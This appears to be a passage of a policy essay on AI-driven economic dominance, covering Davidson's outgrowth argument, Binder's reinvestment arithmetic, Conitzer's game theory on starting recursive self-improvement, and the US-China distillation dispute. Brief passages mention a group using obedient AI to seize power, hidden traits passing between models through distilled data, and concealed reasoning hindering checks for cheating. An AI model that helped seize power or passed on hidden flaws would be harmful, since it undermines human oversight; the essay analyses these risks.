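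Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the industrial revolution, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to all others, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%. China might pass 50% instead if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

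No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden break reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

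Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can study the leader's products instead of inventing each technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by advising, for example, German factories on how to build robots. German engineers could then take the robots apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make.

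How far a copier falls behind depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose a follower takes two years to study a robot and build an equivalent. If the leader's technology doubles in performance every two years, the leader will be one doubling ahead by then. If it doubles every three months, the leader will be eight doublings ahead, a factor of 256. Followers with nearly equal AI could copy much faster, so access to good models would matter even more than access to robots.

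A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow others because that would set a precedent for splits within the bloc. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a single country, whose government could prevent a split, or a bloc united by a shared ideology.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military attack, a serious omission. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can make it do. A country with an enormous economic lead might eventually find a defence against nuclear missiles. Its rivals would have reason to attack its data centres or factories before it did, and a long industrial expansion would give them plenty of time to recognise the threat.

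Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had used obedient AI to seize power might also try. The winner could make its lead permanent by claiming the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

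A single company would find this much harder. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion in capital and had nine months before competitors caught up would need to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, but now thinks the company's chances are somewhat better than that rate suggests, because its AI would have improved much further before the nine months began.

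### The price of holding back

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a simpler example of how quickly a gap could open. Two countries start with equal output and a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything it can and grows at that rate, while the other reinvests half as much and grows at 0.4. After two years, the first produces 4.95 times its original output (e^1.6) and the second 2.23 times (e^0.8), so the first is about 2.2 times as large, which Binder rounds to twice. After five years, the ratio would be 7.4.

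By the same calculation, a country that reinvests everything but pauses growth for one of the two years for safety ends up the same size as one that reinvests only half throughout. A government could also fall behind by spending its surplus on spare capacity and manual controls, which would make a later shutdown possible. A country that was already 2.2 times as large as its rival could pause for one year and still be level at the end of it. A lead can therefore give a country time to be cautious, but countries also hurry because they want a lead.

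The example assumes that the two countries don't trade and that growth is strictly proportional to saving. It also leaves out accidents. A country that rushed and then had to ground a faulty fleet could lose more time than a careful rival had spent on testing.

### The choice to start recursive self-improvement

Conitzer uses game theory to examine what two players should do when each can start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both players. If the risks add up, two starts cause expected damage of 2r to each player. At the other extreme, either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so a second start adds no expected damage. The table gives one player's result in each situation, and the game is the same for the other player.

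| Damage (r) | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the two players' risks add together, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. If r is below 1/2, both players start and both are better off. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by starting but both would prefer that neither did. Above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither needs a treaty to hold back. Conitzer adds that most people at a recent AI safety meeting would have put r well above 3/2.

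If a second developer adds no risk beyond the first, a rival's decision to start already exposes you to the whole danger. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. A candle in either flat could burn down the whole building, so if your neighbour is already lighting candles, you may as well enjoy some too. Both tenants lighting candles is therefore a stable outcome. Neither tenant lighting them is also stable, and is far better for both.

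In this version, a player's best choice depends on what it believes the rival will do. With r at 3/2, starting always gives −1/2, while holding back gives −3/2 times the probability that the rival starts, so holding back is better only if that probability is below one-third. If r were 3, the limit would rise to two-thirds, so a greater shared danger makes restraint easier to justify. Reliable checks on a rival would help most here, because they could bring the perceived probability below the limit.

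Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes, and warns that nobody understands the risks well enough to set r. The model also treats starting as a single decision, although laboratories are automating their research gradually. Conitzer suggests this gradual automation may lead both players into the bad outcome, since everyone is used to pressing ahead with less dangerous AI.

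Conitzer's players are identical, unlike the United States and China. Suppose the risks add up, r is 3/4, and a country short of chips would gain only 1/2 from starting. It would do better to hold back, but a rival that gains 1 would still start. The weaker country would then suffer damage of 3/4 with no benefit. Promising not to start wouldn't persuade its rival to hold back, because the weaker country had no reason to start anyway. It would need something else to bargain with, such as factories or magnets.

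### What a country behind in software may do

A country can respond to rivalry by moving faster on the path where it leads. China's "AI+" policy aims for AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group calls the targets vague, and they cover much more than robots, but local officials under pressure to meet them would have a reason to approve large robot fleets before anyone had tested the software for long.

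A country may also refuse limits in the area where it is strongest. China would lose little by accepting a cap on large training runs, because it has few chips, but a cap on robots would take away its main advantage. The United States has the opposite interests. Each could propose limits that sound fair but mostly restrict the other.

An agreement could allow for such differences, but it would have to cover both paths. The 1972 missile agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, partly because the Americans were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands over the next decade. An AI agreement that capped training runs and ignored factories, or the reverse, might similarly shift competition to the other path.

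### The dispute over distillation

A third response is to copy the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They say the companies used networks of proxies to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and extracted the models' written reasoning as well as their answers.

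The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated methods that could weaken American chip controls. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. The American agencies also have an interest in claiming that distillation is the core of the strategy, since that claim supports tighter controls.

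Distillation could carry safety problems from one country to another. Hidden traits can pass between models through generated data, so a Chinese model might inherit a flaw from an American model whose training the Chinese developers had never seen. Those developers might also copy the American model's abilities without its safeguards.

Attempts to stop distillation could create problems of their own. A developer can protect its best model by keeping it for internal use, but then customers and most regulators can't examine it either. It can also hide the model's written reasoning, which would make it harder for outside researchers to look for cheating. Rivals can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use, so withholding models would widen the American lead just as the software loop sped up. China would then have more reason to rely on its factories or on espionage.

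The dispute could spread to the manufacturing path. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. Rhodium Group warns that China could retaliate by restricting magnets, tungsten or other materials that the makers of those machines need.

### Whether different aims weaken the race

Some experts think the idea of a race is misleading. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China scholar Kyle Chan describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They consider AI transformative, but mainly want to use it in factories, hospitals and public services. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says on the same podcast that American laboratories are chasing the prize while China is chasing the application. If so, China has less reason to panic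 when an American laboratory gets ahead, and the United States has less reason to skip safety tests to keep its lead.

Edelman also thinks American officials often use the race to justify policies they want for other reasons. If so, American leaders might be freer to slow down than they say. But Edelman thinks competition is built more deeply into China's approach, which weakens the hope that China isn't racing.

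China's aims are not uniform either. Rhodium Group says that China is still competing to build the most advanced models, and cites a July memo in which Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, recommitted the company to AGI. Different aims may also do little to reassure a rival. If Davidson's argument is even partly right, the United States could fear a China that wanted only efficient factories, because enough such factories could make China the dominant economy. China could fear an American laboratory that wanted only to cure diseases if the laboratory's models could also break into Chinese computer networks.

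The case for a weaker race is stronger where the two countries use each other's work. Chan notes that many American developers like China's cheap, adaptable open models, and many Chinese developers like Claude. Both countries would lose something if these exchanges stopped, and Chan warns that a crude cutoff could hurt the United States. Export controls have already pushed China to try to build its own entire chip industry, while American officials are looking for magnets outside China. If both succeed, each will be safer from the other's threats but will find it harder to stop the other from going ahead with something dangerous.
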